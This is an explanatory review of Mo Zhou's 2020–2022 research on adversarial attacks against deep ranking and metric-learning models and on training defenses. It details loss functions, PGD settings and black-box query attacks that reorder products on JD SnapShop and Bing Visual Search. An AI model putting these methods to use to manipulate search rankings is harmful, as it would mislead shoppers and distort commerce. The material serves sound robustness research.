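# Mo Zhou's research on adversarial attacks and defenses in deep ranking and metric learning

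## What is deep ranking, and what did Mo Zhou set out to study?

Deep ranking uses a neural network to sort items by their similarity to a query. In visual product search, for example, a shopper uploads a photo and the service returns its own product photos, with the closest match first. Between 2020 and 2022, the computer vision researcher Mo Zhou and several co-authors wrote four papers on how an attacker can manipulate such a ranking and how to train networks that are harder to manipulate. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of a dishonest seller who adds a faint pattern of noise to a product photo. The photo looks the same to a person, but image search now ranks the product higher. Noise on a rival's photo could lower its rank, and a company between the shopper and the search service could tamper with the shopper's photo instead.

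### How a network ranks images

The network takes an image and outputs a list of numbers called the image's embedding. Zhou's later experiments use 512 numbers per image, so each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. To answer a search, the system computes the embedding of the searched image (the query), measures its distance to the embedding of every image in the database (the candidates), and sorts the candidates from nearest to farthest. A candidate at distance 0.5 from the query ranks above one at 0.8. Developers commonly scale every embedding to length 1, which puts all the points on a sphere, so no two are more than 2 apart.

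The order makes sense only if the network maps similar images to nearby points. Training a network to do this is called deep metric learning. Face recognition also relies on it, which is why Zhou's papers cover both shopping and face identification.

The classic training penalty is the triplet loss. It takes three images: an anchor q, a matching image p (another photo of the same product, say) and a non-matching image n. With d for distance, the loss is

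max(0, d(q,p) − d(q,n) + margin).

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhou and Patel, 2022) uses a margin of 0.2. Suppose the anchor shows a running shoe, a second photo of that shoe lies at distance 0.6 from it, and a photo of a boot lies at 0.7. The loss is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.1. The shoe already ranks ahead of the boot, but the gap of 0.1 is smaller than the margin, so training keeps adjusting the network's parameters to widen the gap. If the boot moves out to 0.9 while the shoe stays at 0.6, the sum is −0.1. The loss can't be negative, so it is set to 0, and the triplet stops influencing the training.

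### Perturbations and how an attacker finds them

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks that classify images make mistakes when someone adds a small, carefully computed change, called an adversarial perturbation, to the input. To keep the perturbation small, researchers set a limit, written ε, on how much any pixel's value may change, with values running from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

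An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels per colour, so ε = 0.01 lets each pixel shift by about two and a half levels, which is far too little to notice. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues used limits from 0.01 to 0.06 on product photos. On two sets of tiny greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes, they went up to 0.3, following earlier work on classifiers. A limit of 0.3 allows a shift of about 76 levels, which is easy to see, so those results are evidence about strong attacks but only weak evidence about invisible ones. The 2022 paper used 8/255, or about 0.03.

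The standard way to compute a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker first writes down a loss that is low when the attack succeeds. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would lower the loss. PGD then repeats two steps:

1. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the helpful direction.
2. Clip any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.

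Each step is x ← Clip(x − α · sign(∇L(x))), where α is the step size. With the 2020 paper's settings, an attack at ε = 0.01 takes ten steps of one brightness level each, which is very little computation.

PGD needs the gradient, which requires the model's parameters to compute. An attacker who has the parameters can carry out a white-box attack. An outsider facing a commercial search engine has no access to parameters or gradients and has to mount a black-box attack. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) add that the service rarely shows exact similarity scores, displays only the top of the ranking, and may treat a burst of repeated queries as an attack. The outsider can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one, or submit many slightly different queries and learn from the results.

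### Training against attacks

Adversarial training is the best-established defense. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its usual form in 2017, for classifiers, as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over r of L(x + r; θ) ], where no entry of r exceeds ε in size.

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a training image and r for the perturbation. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most, usually by PGD. The outer problem is to update the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With Zhou and Patel's default of eight PGD steps, each update takes about nine gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

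Adversarial training poses an extra difficulty for ranking models because it can lead the network to give every image the same embedding, which makes it useless for search. Researchers call this model collapse. In a collapsed network, both distances in the triplet loss are zero, so the loss equals the margin, 0.2, for every triplet. A triplet has a loss above 0.2 when the wrong image lies nearer to the anchor than the matching one, and strong perturbations produce many such triplets. Collapse is then an easy way to reduce the loss. Zhou's defenses are largely attempts to get the benefit of adversarial training without collapse.

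### Why attacks on classifiers do not carry over directly

A classifier processes each image separately. It scores every class and picks the highest, so an attacker only has to raise a wrong class's score above the right one's. In deep ranking, a candidate's rank depends on the query and on every other candidate in the database. Moving a product photo slightly closer to the query may raise it a hundred places or none, depending on how many other products lie in between.

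Rank is also a whole number, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow. Almost any tiny movement of the embedding leaves the rank unchanged, making the gradient zero, and where the rank does change, it jumps, so the gradient is undefined. A class label is discrete as well, but the scores behind it vary smoothly, and attackers use those. Zhou and colleagues used distances between embeddings, which also vary smoothly. They wrote the order they wanted as a set of inequalities between these distances and penalized each violated inequality, much as the triplet loss does.

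Other groups had studied related problems. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, point out that spoiling the top result is not enough, because people judge a search engine by the whole list. Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, studied systems that match the same person across surveillance cameras. Developers often train these networks as classifiers, then drop the classes and compare distances between images when the system is in use. If an attack on the classifier pushes two images across a class boundary together, the distance between them can stay roughly the same, so the matching still works.

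All of this is a good reason to change the attacker's loss function, but a weaker reason to call the existing attacks "incompatible with the ranking scenario", as the 2020 paper does, since PGD and the limit ε carry over unchanged. Defenses seem to carry over less well. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025), a paper by other researchers, adapts several classifier defenses to metric learning, including plain adversarial training, and finds that they work poorly.

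### Zhou and the four papers

Zhou earned his bachelor's and master's degrees under Zhenxing Niu at Xidian University in China, his affiliation on the 2020 paper. He then worked as a research assistant with Le Wang at Xi'an Jiaotong University, his affiliation on both 2021 papers, before going on to a doctorate under Vishal Patel at Johns Hopkins University. He is now an applied scientist at Amazon. His current research is mostly on vision-language models, which handle images and text together, and on keeping models accurate on data that differ from their training data. He has listed 14 published papers since 2016 and three preprints, so the work on attacking and defending rankings is a fairly small part of his research. He has stayed involved in the subject by helping to organize workshops on adversarial robustness in 2023 and 2024.

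The 2020 paper, written with Niu, Wang, Qilin Zhang and Gang Hua for ECCV, defined attacks that raise or lower chosen items in a ranking and proposed a first defense. At ICCV 2021, the same five, joined by Yinghui Xu and Nanning Zheng, presented a subtler attack that puts a handful of top-ranked products into an order the attacker chooses. They tested it on JD SnapShop, the image search of a large online retailer. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a preprint released that June, extends the 2020 paper with a stronger defense and a single score for a model's robustness. IEEE TPAMI published it in 2024. At CVPR 2022, Zhou and Patel presented a defense that they report is more robust than the preprint's and takes less computation to train.

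The stated motives for the work broadened over time. The 2020 paper focuses mostly on security and on sellers manipulating a search engine, and it uses "fair" to describe a ranking that follows visual similarity. The 2022 paper states that the vulnerability raises "security, safety, and fairness concerns" in applications of metric learning, and gives the example of someone evading or fooling a face-identification system.

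### What existed before 2020

Attacks on image search are older than deep ranking. Thanh-Toan Do and colleagues attacked systems built on SIFT, a hand-designed method that describes an image by its distinctive local points. Such attacks could help forgers, because a copied image goes undetected if the system fails to match it.

The first attacks on neural networks for image search mainly tried to make the search fail. Li and colleagues computed one universal perturbation that spoils the results for most images it is added to. On standard collections of Oxford and Paris landmark photos, it cut the usual accuracy measures by at least 50%, and they report that it also disturbed the results of Google Images. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019) pushed the query's embedding as far as possible from where it started, which requires no labels or class boundaries.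 They also saw that the method could give some protection to people who share photos, because criminals can search those photos for homes with valuables in them, and a photo altered this way breaks the search.

In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) altered a picture of a flower until it retrieved the same images as a hidden photo of something else, so that a user could check whether a private picture was in a search engine's index without submitting that picture.

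The closest predecessor to Zhou's work is the paper on person re-identification. Bai and colleagues perturbed the database images and could move them up or down the ranking. In their opening illustration, the similarity between a person's photo and a true match falls from 0.829 to 0.105, and the match drops down the ranking. The similarity to a stranger rises from 0.120 to 0.803, and the stranger appears near the top. They also tried a defense, retraining the network on a mix of clean and perturbed images.

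In 2020, Zhou and colleagues wrote that theirs was the first work that "thoroughly studies the adversarial ranking attack and defense". They cited earlier attacks on ranking by Li's and Liu's groups but not Bai's paper, which had already covered raising and lowering the rank of a chosen image and defending against such attacks. The 2020 paper still added a good deal. Its loss compares the perturbed image with the other candidates, while Bai's only shrinks or stretches the distance to the query image. Its attack also handles several queries at once, and can promote or demote chosen products by altering only the query, in a way meant to keep the rest of the results looking normal.

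A year later, Zhou and colleagues did credit Bai's group, alongside their own 2020 paper, with deliberately changing items' ranks. They then made the narrower claim that nobody before them had tampered with the relative order of chosen items in deep ranking. That claim is easier to accept because none of the earlier attacks described here was designed to rearrange particular items relative to one another.

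## How can an invisible change to an image alter a ranking?

A small change to a photo moves its embedding, which changes every distance measured from that embedding. To alter the ranking, an attacker has to find a direction that reorders the results and move the embedding far enough along it without visibly changing the photo.

### From a rank to a loss

Suppose a seller wants a product photo to come first when shoppers search with a particular image. In 2020 Zhou and colleagues named this a Candidate Attack, or CA+ for short, because the attacker alters a candidate to raise its rank. First place means that the seller's photo c is nearer to the query q than any rival photo x, which gives one inequality per rival: d(q,c) < d(q,x). An inequality that fails adds the difference between the two distances to the loss, and one that holds adds nothing. The CA+ loss is the total over all the queries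 the attacker cares about (Q) and all the images in the database (X):

L(CA+) = Σ over q in Q, Σ over x in X, of max(0, d(q,c) − d(q,x)).

If three rival images are at distances 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 from a query and the seller's photo is at 0.9, the photo ranks third and the loss is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6. If PGD finds pixel changes that bring the photo to 0.6, it rises to second place and the loss drops to 0.1. Unlike the rank, the loss falls with every small movement towards the query, so PGD can follow its gradient. Each term is a triplet loss without the margin, since the seller gains nothing by beating a rival by a wide gap.

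CA- lowers a candidate's rank by swapping the two distances in each term, so each rival adds to the loss as long as it is farther from the query than the candidate is. The Query Attacks, QA+ and QA-, use the same terms to raise or lower a set of chosen candidates, but they alter the query image instead of the candidate image.

Bai's group had used a simpler attack that only shrinks or stretches the distance to the query. Zhou and colleagues compared it with CA+ on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The two did almost equally well at raising a candidate for a single query, with the simple attack bringing it to the top 3.0% on average and CA+ to the top 2.1%. With ten queries at once, the simple attack reached the top 22.2% and CA+ the top 17.9%. This makes sense because moving closer to a single query can only help, but with several queries the simple attack can keep moving the candidate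 closer to one for which it already ranks first.

### Why small pixel changes add up

Zhou and colleagues use an explanation that Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed in 2014. A neural network repeatedly computes weighted sums of its inputs. If an attacker shifts each of n pixel values by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift increases the sum. The total increase is ε × n × h, where h is the average size of the weights.

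A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 values, while a 224 × 224 colour photo has 150,528. With ε = 0.01 and an average weight of 0.01, the sum would move by about 0.08 for the small image and about 15 for the photo. The difference is less extreme in real networks, since their first layers process small patches and their weights tend to be smaller where there are more inputs. Even so, large photos might need less noise per pixel than tiny images because they have more values to change.

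### How far the attacks moved a candidate

Zhou and colleagues trained ordinary ranking networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and Stanford Online Products, a set of 120,000 eBay photos of about 23,000 products. They attacked every image in each test set. They expressed ranks as percentages of the full list, with 0% at the top. To test raising ranks, they paired queries and candidates at random, so the average starting rank was 50%. To test lowering ranks, they used pairs that the network already considered close matches.

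On the product photos, ε = 0.01 was enough for almost complete control over a candidate's rank. CA+ moved candidates from an average rank of 50% to 0.0%, and CA- moved them from 1.9% to 99.7%. If the database held all 120,000 photos, an average that rounds to 0.0% would be about 60th place or higher. When the attacker optimized one photo for ten queries at once, the photo still reached an average rank of 2.6%.

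The small greyscale images were much harder to attack. At ε = 0.01, CA+ only raised a candidate to 44.6% on MNIST and 36.6% on Fashion-MNIST. At ε = 0.3, where the noise is plainly visible, it raised a candidate to 2.1% and 1.3%, though 1.3% is still only about 130th place among Fashion-MNIST's 10,000 test images.

The authors took the contrast to mean that networks trained on harder datasets are easier to attack, and speculated that commercial systems might be easier still. But their comparison can't separate the effect of the data's difficulty from that of other differences. The product photos have far more pixels, and they were ranked with ResNet-18, a much deeper network than the three-layer one used for the small images.

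The attacker in these tests is also unusually well informed, knowing the network, the database and the exact query images. The scores cover only the queries for which the attacker optimized the photo. A real seller doesn't know which photos shoppers will upload, so a test on new photos of the same products would better measure what a seller could do.

### Altering the query without spoiling the search

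A change to a candidate moves one item in the list, but a change to the query can move everything. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a lamp photo that, once altered, brings up shelves and toasters. A shopper would notice that something was wrong. They therefore added a semantics-preserving term, a second penalty that tries to hold the five best of the other results near the top. For QA- the full loss is

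L(QA-) + ξ × L(QA+ for the results to keep),

where the weight ξ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the results normal. The table gives average ranks on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with one chosen candidate.

| Weight ξ | QA+: chosen candidate (from 50%) | QA+: results to keep | QA-: chosen candidate (from 0.5%) | QA-: results to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 33.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
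| 1 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 55.5% | 35.6% |
| 100 | 14.1% | 0.6% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 37.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

Without the term, QA- sends the chosen candidate to 94.1%, but the other top results fall with it because the attack moves the query to another part of the embedding space. With the authors' usual weight of 100 for QA-, the candidate falls only to 8.6%. Lowering a candidate is difficult because it and the results to keep all start close to the query, so the attacker has to push one away while keeping the rest close. For QA+, the authors chose a weight of 1.

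In a list of 10,000 digits, a rank of 8.6% is about 860th place, which a shopper who sees 50 results would never reach. Lowering an image that far is a success for the attacker, but raising one to 6.3%, or about 630th place, has no visible effect. The results the attacker wanted to keep near the top, at 1.6%, or about 160th place, have also left the first 50. The list might still look normal, since MNIST has about a thousand test images of each digit and other images of the right digit can take their places.

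On the product photos, the attacker gave up much less. At ε = 0.01, QA+ raised a candidate from 50% to 4.8% and QA- lowered one from 0.5% to 54.9%, while the results the attacker wanted to preserve stayed within the top 0.3% on average. Controlling several candidates at once was harder. With ten, QA+ reached 25.8% and QA- reached 21.9%.

In the journal extension, Zhou and colleagues made the term stricter by having its weight grow exponentially, up to one billion, as the results it should preserve slip down the list. On Fashion-MNIST at about ε = 0.3, QA+ raised a candidate only to 40.3%, compared with 6.3% in 2020. Most of the gap probably comes from the stricter term, though the two networks also differed somewhat.

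### Using the attacks without access to the model

Everything so far assumes a white-box attack. In 2020 Zhou and colleagues ran two further tests that they thought pointed towards practical black-box attacks. The first tested whether perturbations computed on one network worked on another, using three networks trained on MNIST. CA+ perturbations that moved a digit's rank from 50% to 2.1% on the network they were computed on moved it only to 28.6% and 31.3% on the other two. A CA- perturbation that moved a digit to 93.9% on the small network it was computed on moved it to just 9.3% on ResNet-18. Query Attacks barely transferred. Perturbations transferred hardly better between two separately trained copies of the same network than between two different designs, and CA+ transferred even less well on Fashion-MNIST.

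The second test looked for a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that works on any image. The authors computed one from 5% of the test images and tried it on another 5%. On the main MNIST network, it raised unseen candidates from 50% to 18.5% in the ranking, and a pattern designed to lower candidates moved them from 0.7% to 9.4%. Both patterns had much weaker effects than noise computed for each image.

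Universal patterns worked better on one of the Fashion-MNIST networks, where they raised unseen candidates to 7.3% and lowered others to 84.9%. The poor result on the main MNIST network is therefore weak evidence about universal patterns in general. An attacker can reuse such a pattern on every photo instead of computing a new one each time, but still needs the network's parameters to compute it.

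Both tests used small greyscale images, and the paper compares the MNIST results with white-box figures for ε = 0.3. The tests are therefore weak evidence that an invisible attack would work on an unknown product search engine.

### Putting chosen products in a chosen order

QA+ raises a group of products without controlling their order within the group. In the 2021 Order Attack, the attacker picks several products that already rank near the top and alters the query so that they appear in a specified order. Zhou and colleagues imagine a website that pretends to promote a bestseller, A, and displays an altered photo of it. A shopper who searches with that photo sees a rival product C first, then B, then A, and nothing looks wrong because all three are reasonable results.

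The desired order is a chain of inequalities, d(q,C) < d(q,B) < d(q,A), which can be split into one inequality for each pair of products. Three products make three pairs, and five make ten. As before, each failed inequality adds the difference between its two distances to the loss. Zhou and colleagues also add a weighted QA+ loss for the chosen products, to keep them from dropping in the ranking while the attack reorders them.

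Some orders are impossible, however large the perturbation. Suppose the embeddings of A, B and C are evenly spaced on a straight line, with B in the middle, and the attacker wants the order A, C, B. For A to rank above C, the query must lie on A's side of B. For C to rank above B, it must lie on C's side of the midpoint between B and C. No point satisfies both conditions, so the best the attacker can do is an order that gets as many pairs right as possible.

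Kendall's rank correlation is therefore the measure of success. It is the number of pairs in the desired order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect match scores 1 and a complete reversal scores −1. The experiments use random target orders, so an unaltered query gets half the pairs right by chance and scores 0 on average.

In white-box tests on five product photos at ε = 4/255, the need to keep the products near the top limited the attack more than geometry did. Without the QA+ term, the attack reached a correlation of 0.932, meaning about 97% of pairs were in the desired order. But the products' average position, counting the top result as 0, went from 2 to 974, too low for shoppers to see. With the term, the average position was 4.9 and the correlation was 0.448, or about 72% of pairs in the desired order.

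### Scoring an order from the visible results

An outsider doesn't have the gradients that this loss requires, and usually doesn't have the distances either. Zhou and colleagues replaced the loss with Short-range Ranking Correlation, which needs only the visible part of the results. Each pair of chosen products scores +1 if it appears in the desired order, and −1 if it appears in the wrong order or if either product has dropped out of the visible results. The final score is the average over all pairs.

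In the paper's example, the original list is A, B, C, D, E and the attacker wants A, E, D, C, B. The four pairs that include A are already in the right order, since A comes first in both lists. The other six are reversed, so the score is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. An altered query that produces exactly the desired order scores 1. If the other four products came out in the right order but A dropped out of the visible results, the four pairs with A would count against the attacker and the score would be (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. This penalty for missing products serves the same purpose as the QA+ term in the white-box attack.

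This score has no gradient, so the attacker estimates one by submitting slightly different versions of the query and moving towards those that score better. Zhou and his colleagues compared five search methods and chose one called SPSA for the tests on real services. They found that the search should start from the unaltered photo, because a random start can push every chosen product out of view. If all nearby versions also score −1, the attacker can't tell which changes would help.

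They first tried this on their own networks, allowing 1,000 queries per attack and showing the attacker only the top 50 results. With five product photos and ε = 4/255, SPSA reached an average score of 0.287. Submitting random noise and keeping the best attempt reached 0.216, so trying many versions accounted for much of the gain. In a separate run of 1,000 attacks on product photos, SPSA achieved the exact target order 66 times. Without an attack, a random target would match the original list about 8 times in 1,000.

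### Tests on JD SnapShop and Bing

JD SnapShop accepts a photo and returns the 50 most similar products, which matches the simulated setting. For the showcase, Zhou and colleagues searched with a photo of traditional Chinese clothing. Using 200 queries over about 170 seconds, they altered the photo so that the top five products appeared in exactly the order they wanted. No pixel value changed by more than 1/255, a single brightness level.

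The service does return similarity scores, which the authors ignored to make the test harder. The scores help explain why so little noise was enough, because the attack had to reorder products that the service already scored as about equally similar to the query. The products originally ranked second to fifth had scores between 0.570 and 0.634, and the altered photo gave them scores between 0.572 and 0.590.

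Zhou and colleagues then ran larger tests on JD SnapShop and on Bing Visual Search, Microsoft's image search, with 100 queries per attack. Each attack used a random product photo and a random target order. The smallest perturbations had less effect on Bing, so they used a limit of 8/255 there.

| Service | Limit ε | Products to reorder | Attacks | Mean correlation | Pairs in the desired order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
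| JD SnapShop | 1/255 | 5 | 204 | 0.390 | 70% |
| JD SnapShop | 1/255 | 10 | 200 | 0.187 | 59% |
| JD SnapShop | 1/255 | 25 | 153 | 0.039 | 52% |
| Bing | 8/255 | 5 | 105 | 0.452 | 73% |
| Bing | 8/255 | 10 | 95 | 0.152 | 58% |
| Bing | 8/255 | 25 | 93 | 0.001 | 50% |

With five products, the attack clearly had an effect on both services, though a typical attempt had a much weaker effect than the showcased example. Individual scores on JD ranged from −0.6 to 1. With 25 products, the effect was tiny on JD and absent on Bing. The published averages cover only SPSA, so they can't be used to determine how much of the effect random noise would have produced with the same number of queries.

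A larger perturbation doesn't help the attack much on JD, because the chosen products start to drop out of the top results. In trials with random noise, most of them stayed in the top 50 at 2/255, but nearly all had dropped out at 16/255. Even tiny perturbations sometimes removed a product. In searches for white shoes and for a vase, the top product disappeared from the results entirely.

The attack also fails where products have tied scores. For a photo of a machine learning textbook, JD gave the results from 22nd to 50th place the same score, and the attack could not change their order.

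Order Attacks don't transfer between models either. On Fashion-MNIST, Zhou and colleagues computed altered queries on one network and tried them on others, including networks of the same design trained from a different random start. The correlations were about −0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.27 to 0.41 on the original networks. An outsider therefore has to run the search on the target service, and JD allowed each free user 500 queries a day.

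## Can a ranking model be trained to resist these attacks?

Training can make a ranking network much harder to manipulate, but it also makes ordinary searches less accurate, and many attacks still succeed. When Zhou and colleagues tried Madry's min-max training on a ranking network in 2020, the training loss diverged, possibly because the perturbed images were too hard to learn from. Over the next two years, Zhou and his co-authors developed three other defenses.

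### Training on displaced embeddings

The 2020 defense, which Zhou and colleagues later named Embedding-Shifted Triplet, relies on the fact that all the attacks have to move an embedding a long way, even though CA+ and CA- often move it in opposite directions. They used PGD to find the perturbation that moves each training image's embedding as far as possible, in any direction. They then perturbed all three images of every triplet this way and trained the network on them with the usual triplet loss. A network that learns to place these images correctly should also keep its embeddings fairly still under attack.

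The defense worked well on the small greyscale images. On MNIST, R@1 fell only from 99.1% to 98.3%, and CA+ at ε = 0.3 raised a candidate's rank from 50% to 30.7%, compared with 2.1% on the undefended network. On Fashion-MNIST, the same attack raised a candidate to 32.5%, compared with 1.3% without the defense, but R@1 fell from 88.8% to 79.6%.

On Stanford Online Products, the defense reduced accuracy far more and gave less protection. R@1 dropped from 63.1% to 46.4%, so the top result was wrong for more than half of the queries. CA- still lowered a candidate's rank from 2.0% to 66.4% at ε = 0.01, and to 97.3% at ε = 0.06. At ε = 0.06, CA+ raised a candidate's rank to 0.1%, almost as high as on the undefended network.

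The group also tried the Order Attack on networks with this defense. With five product photos and full access to the network, the defense lowered the attack's rank correlation from 0.396 to 0.216 at ε = 2/255. At 16/255, the correlation was slightly higher on the defended network than on the undefended one (0.526 compared with 0.481), possibly because the defended network kept the chosen products closer to the top. That would have reduced the penalty for dropped products in the attacker's loss, so PGD could optimize mainly for their order. When the attack had no access to the network, the defense lowered the correlation from 0.303 to 0.069 at the same limit. But with 25 products, even this black-box attack did better against the defended network, scoring 0.162 compared with 0.103 on the undefended one.

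### Why the direction of the shift matters

In the 2021 preprint, Zhou and colleagues argue that moving embeddings in arbitrary directions produces a "misleading gradient". For example, the embeddings might lie along a line, with the anchor at 0, the matching image at 0.1 and the non-matching image at 1. The perturbations might move them to 1.2, 0.3 and 0.8 respectively. The triplet loss then pushes the non-matching image away from the displaced anchor, from 0.8 towards 0, so training brings the non-matching image closer to the anchor's original position.

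Arbitrary shifts also waste training data, because a perturbation can happen to move the matching image towards the anchor and the non-matching image away from it. The loss may then be zero on a triplet the network had not yet learned, so the network learns nothing from it in that round.

Their new defense, Anti-Collapse Triplet, uses PGD to pull the embeddings of the matching and non-matching images together, then trains the network to separate them. The "collapse" in the name is the merging of these two embeddings into one point. Because the anchor is unperturbed, the triplet loss pulls the matching image towards it and pushes the non-matching image away.

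The method also limits how difficult a triplet can become. Once the two embeddings coincide, they are equally far from the anchor, so the loss equals the margin of 0.2 and PGD stops. In min-max training, the loss could in principle reach 2.2, if the matching image were at the maximum distance of 2 from the anchor and the non-matching image were at 0.

### Measuring robustness with one score

To compare defenses, Zhou and colleagues introduced the Empirical Robustness Score (ERS). They run nine white-box attacks with 32 PGD steps each, take ten measurements, convert each to a scale from 0 to 100, and average them. Higher scores mean more resistance. The perturbation limit ε is 8/255 for photos and 77/255 for greyscale images.

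The table shows how the score works for a collapsed network that Zhou and Patel trained on CUB, a collection of bird photos. The network's R@1 was 0.8%, so it was useless for search. In the conversions, z is the measured value. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

| Goal of the attack | Measurement (z) | Conversion | Collapsed network | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
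| Raise a candidate (CA+) | Final rank, % | 2z | 19.8 | 39.6 |
| Lower a candidate (CA-) | Final rank, % | 100 − z | 92.4 | 7.6 |
| Raise a candidate through the query (QA+) | Final rank, % | 2z | 42.0 | 84.0 |
| Lower a candidate through the query (QA-) | Final rank, % | 100 − z | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| Make the query resemble a random image | Cosine similarity | 100(1 − z) | 1.000 | 0.0 |
| Move the query as far as possible | Distance moved | 100(1 − z/2) | 0.000 | 100.0 |
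| Move the query as far as possible | R@1, % | z | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bring wrong images near and push right ones away | R@1, % | z | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bring the nearest wrong image closer | R@1, % | z | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Push the top result out of the first four | Share that stay, % | z | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The average is 29.7, close to the 31.3 that Anti-Collapse Triplet achieved on the same photos. A third of the collapsed network's points come from its embeddings not moving, which is easy to achieve when every image has the same embedding. An ERS therefore means little without the corresponding R@1.

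Most networks also can't reach a score of 100, because three of the ten measurements are R@1 under attack. A perfectly robust network with an ordinary R@1 of 54% could score at most about 86. Averaging is another drawback for security, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. The nine attacks don't include the Order Attack.

Zhou and colleagues also used ERS to test their explanation of the first defense's faults. They changed that defense, Embedding-Shifted Triplet, to leave the anchor unperturbed, and its score on CUB rose from 5.3 to 26.6. The newer defense, Anti-Collapse Triplet, scored 33.9. Across their five datasets, this change produced between 60% and 82% of the newer defense's gain over the older one, which is good evidence that misleading gradients were a problem.

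On Fashion-MNIST, they instead raised the margin from 0.2 to 0.8 so that fewer triplets would drop out of training. The older defense's ERS rose from 36.4 to 63.9, while its R@1 fell from 78.6% to 77.1%. Anti-Collapse Triplet still scored higher on both, with an ERS of 67.7 and an R@1 of 79.4%.

Another variant directly penalized how far an attack could move an embedding. It cut the distance moved to 0.022, compared with 0.450 for Anti-Collapse Triplet, but had a lower ERS of 59.0 and an R@1 of 71.2%. The authors note that a network can reduce this distance by shrinking the whole embedding space. The results fit that explanation, since an attack could still give the query a cosine similarity of 0.964 with a random image. Limiting shifts does not protect a model if its embeddings are crowded together, which undermines the original reasoning behind the 2020 defense.

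### Making triplets hard, but not too hard

Anti-Collapse Triplet teaches the network little when PGD fails to pull the two embeddings together, as often happens with few steps. Zhou and Patel replaced this indirect goal with a number that they could control, the hardness of a triplet:

H = d(a,p) − d(a,n),

where a is the anchor, p the matching image and n the non-matching image. Hardness runs from −2 to 2, and the triplet loss is simply max(0, H + margin). Their method, Hardness Manipulation, perturbs all three images to minimize

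max(0, target − H)².

While H is below the target, each PGD step is the same as one that maximizes the triplet loss. When H reaches the target, the expression becomes zero and the perturbation stops growing. A target of 2 gives min-max training, a target equal to the triplet's own hardness gives ordinary training, and targets in between give training between these two extremes.

Choosing the target was difficult. At first, Zhou and Patel used the hardness of another, unperturbed triplet with the same anchor. They compared five ways of picking triplets, which gave 20 combinations for adversarial training. Ten made the model collapse, and only two produced an ERS above 14. In both, the target came from triplets whose hardness was between −0.2 and 0, so the matching image was already closer to the anchor than the non-matching one, but by less than the margin.

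They then designed a target that stays in this range and rises as the network improves:

target = −margin × normalized loss.

The normalized loss is the loss from the previous training step divided by 0.2, with a maximum of 1. Suppose a triplet has distances of 0.6 to the matching image and 0.8 to the non-matching one, so H = −0.2. With a margin of 0.2, its loss is 0, and the network would learn nothing from it in ordinary training. If the previous loss was 0.1, the normalized loss is 0.5 and the target for H is −0.1. PGD might then change the distances to 0.65 and 0.75, which raises H to −0.1 and the loss to 0.1, so the network can learn from the triplet.

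Early in training, when the loss is 0.2 or more, the target is −0.2 and this triplet stays as it is. If the loss falls to 0.04, the target rises to −0.04 and the perturbed triplets get harder. This is meant to let the network learn good embeddings before it trains on stronger perturbations.

However, the target doesn't normally rise to 0. A loss of 0.1 sets a target of −0.1, and a triplet at −0.1 has a loss of 0.1, so training tends to settle there. Zhou and Patel report that it did settle near there, though they attribute this to the difficulty of the optimization. This settling helps explain why a fixed target of −0.1 performed about as well as the rising target. On CUB, the fixed target had an R@1 of 36.8% and an ERS of 33.8, compared with 38.0% and 32.4 for the rising target. A fixed target of 0 produced the collapsed network in the table above.

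The full 2022 method adds an intra-class term to the loss:

λ × max(0, d(a,a′) − d(a,p)),

where a′ is the perturbed anchor and λ is a weight, usually 0.5. It penalizes the network if the perturbed anchor lies farther from the original than the matching image does. This is meant to stop attacks from rearranging items within a class, such as several photos of the same product.

On Cars, a collection of car photos, the term raised ERS from 42.4 to 47.9 and lowered R@1 from 63.2% to 61.7%. On CUB, ERS rose by only about one point, and on the product photos both measures fell slightly. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that the term increases the tendency to collapse. With the term, an attack on CUB that makes the query resemble a random image reached a cosine similarity of 0.806, compared with 0.567 without it.

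### What robustness costs in accuracy

The next table compares the defenses at eight PGD steps per training update. Each cell gives R@1 in percent, followed by ERS.

| Training method | CUB (birds) | Cars | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 53.9 / 3.8 | 62.5 / 3.6 | 62.9 / 4.0 |
| Embedding-Shifted Triplet | 37.1 / 7.9 | 57.1 / 4.4 | 52.7 / 19.0 |
| Anti-Collapse Triplet | 30.6 / 31.3 | 46.8 / 39.8 | 45.3 / 49.5 |
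| Hardness Manipulation with rising target | 38.0 / 32.4 | 63.2 / 42.4 | 49.0 / 61.7 |
| Full 2022 method | 37.2 / 33.5 | 61.7 / 47.9 | 48.3 / 61.2 |

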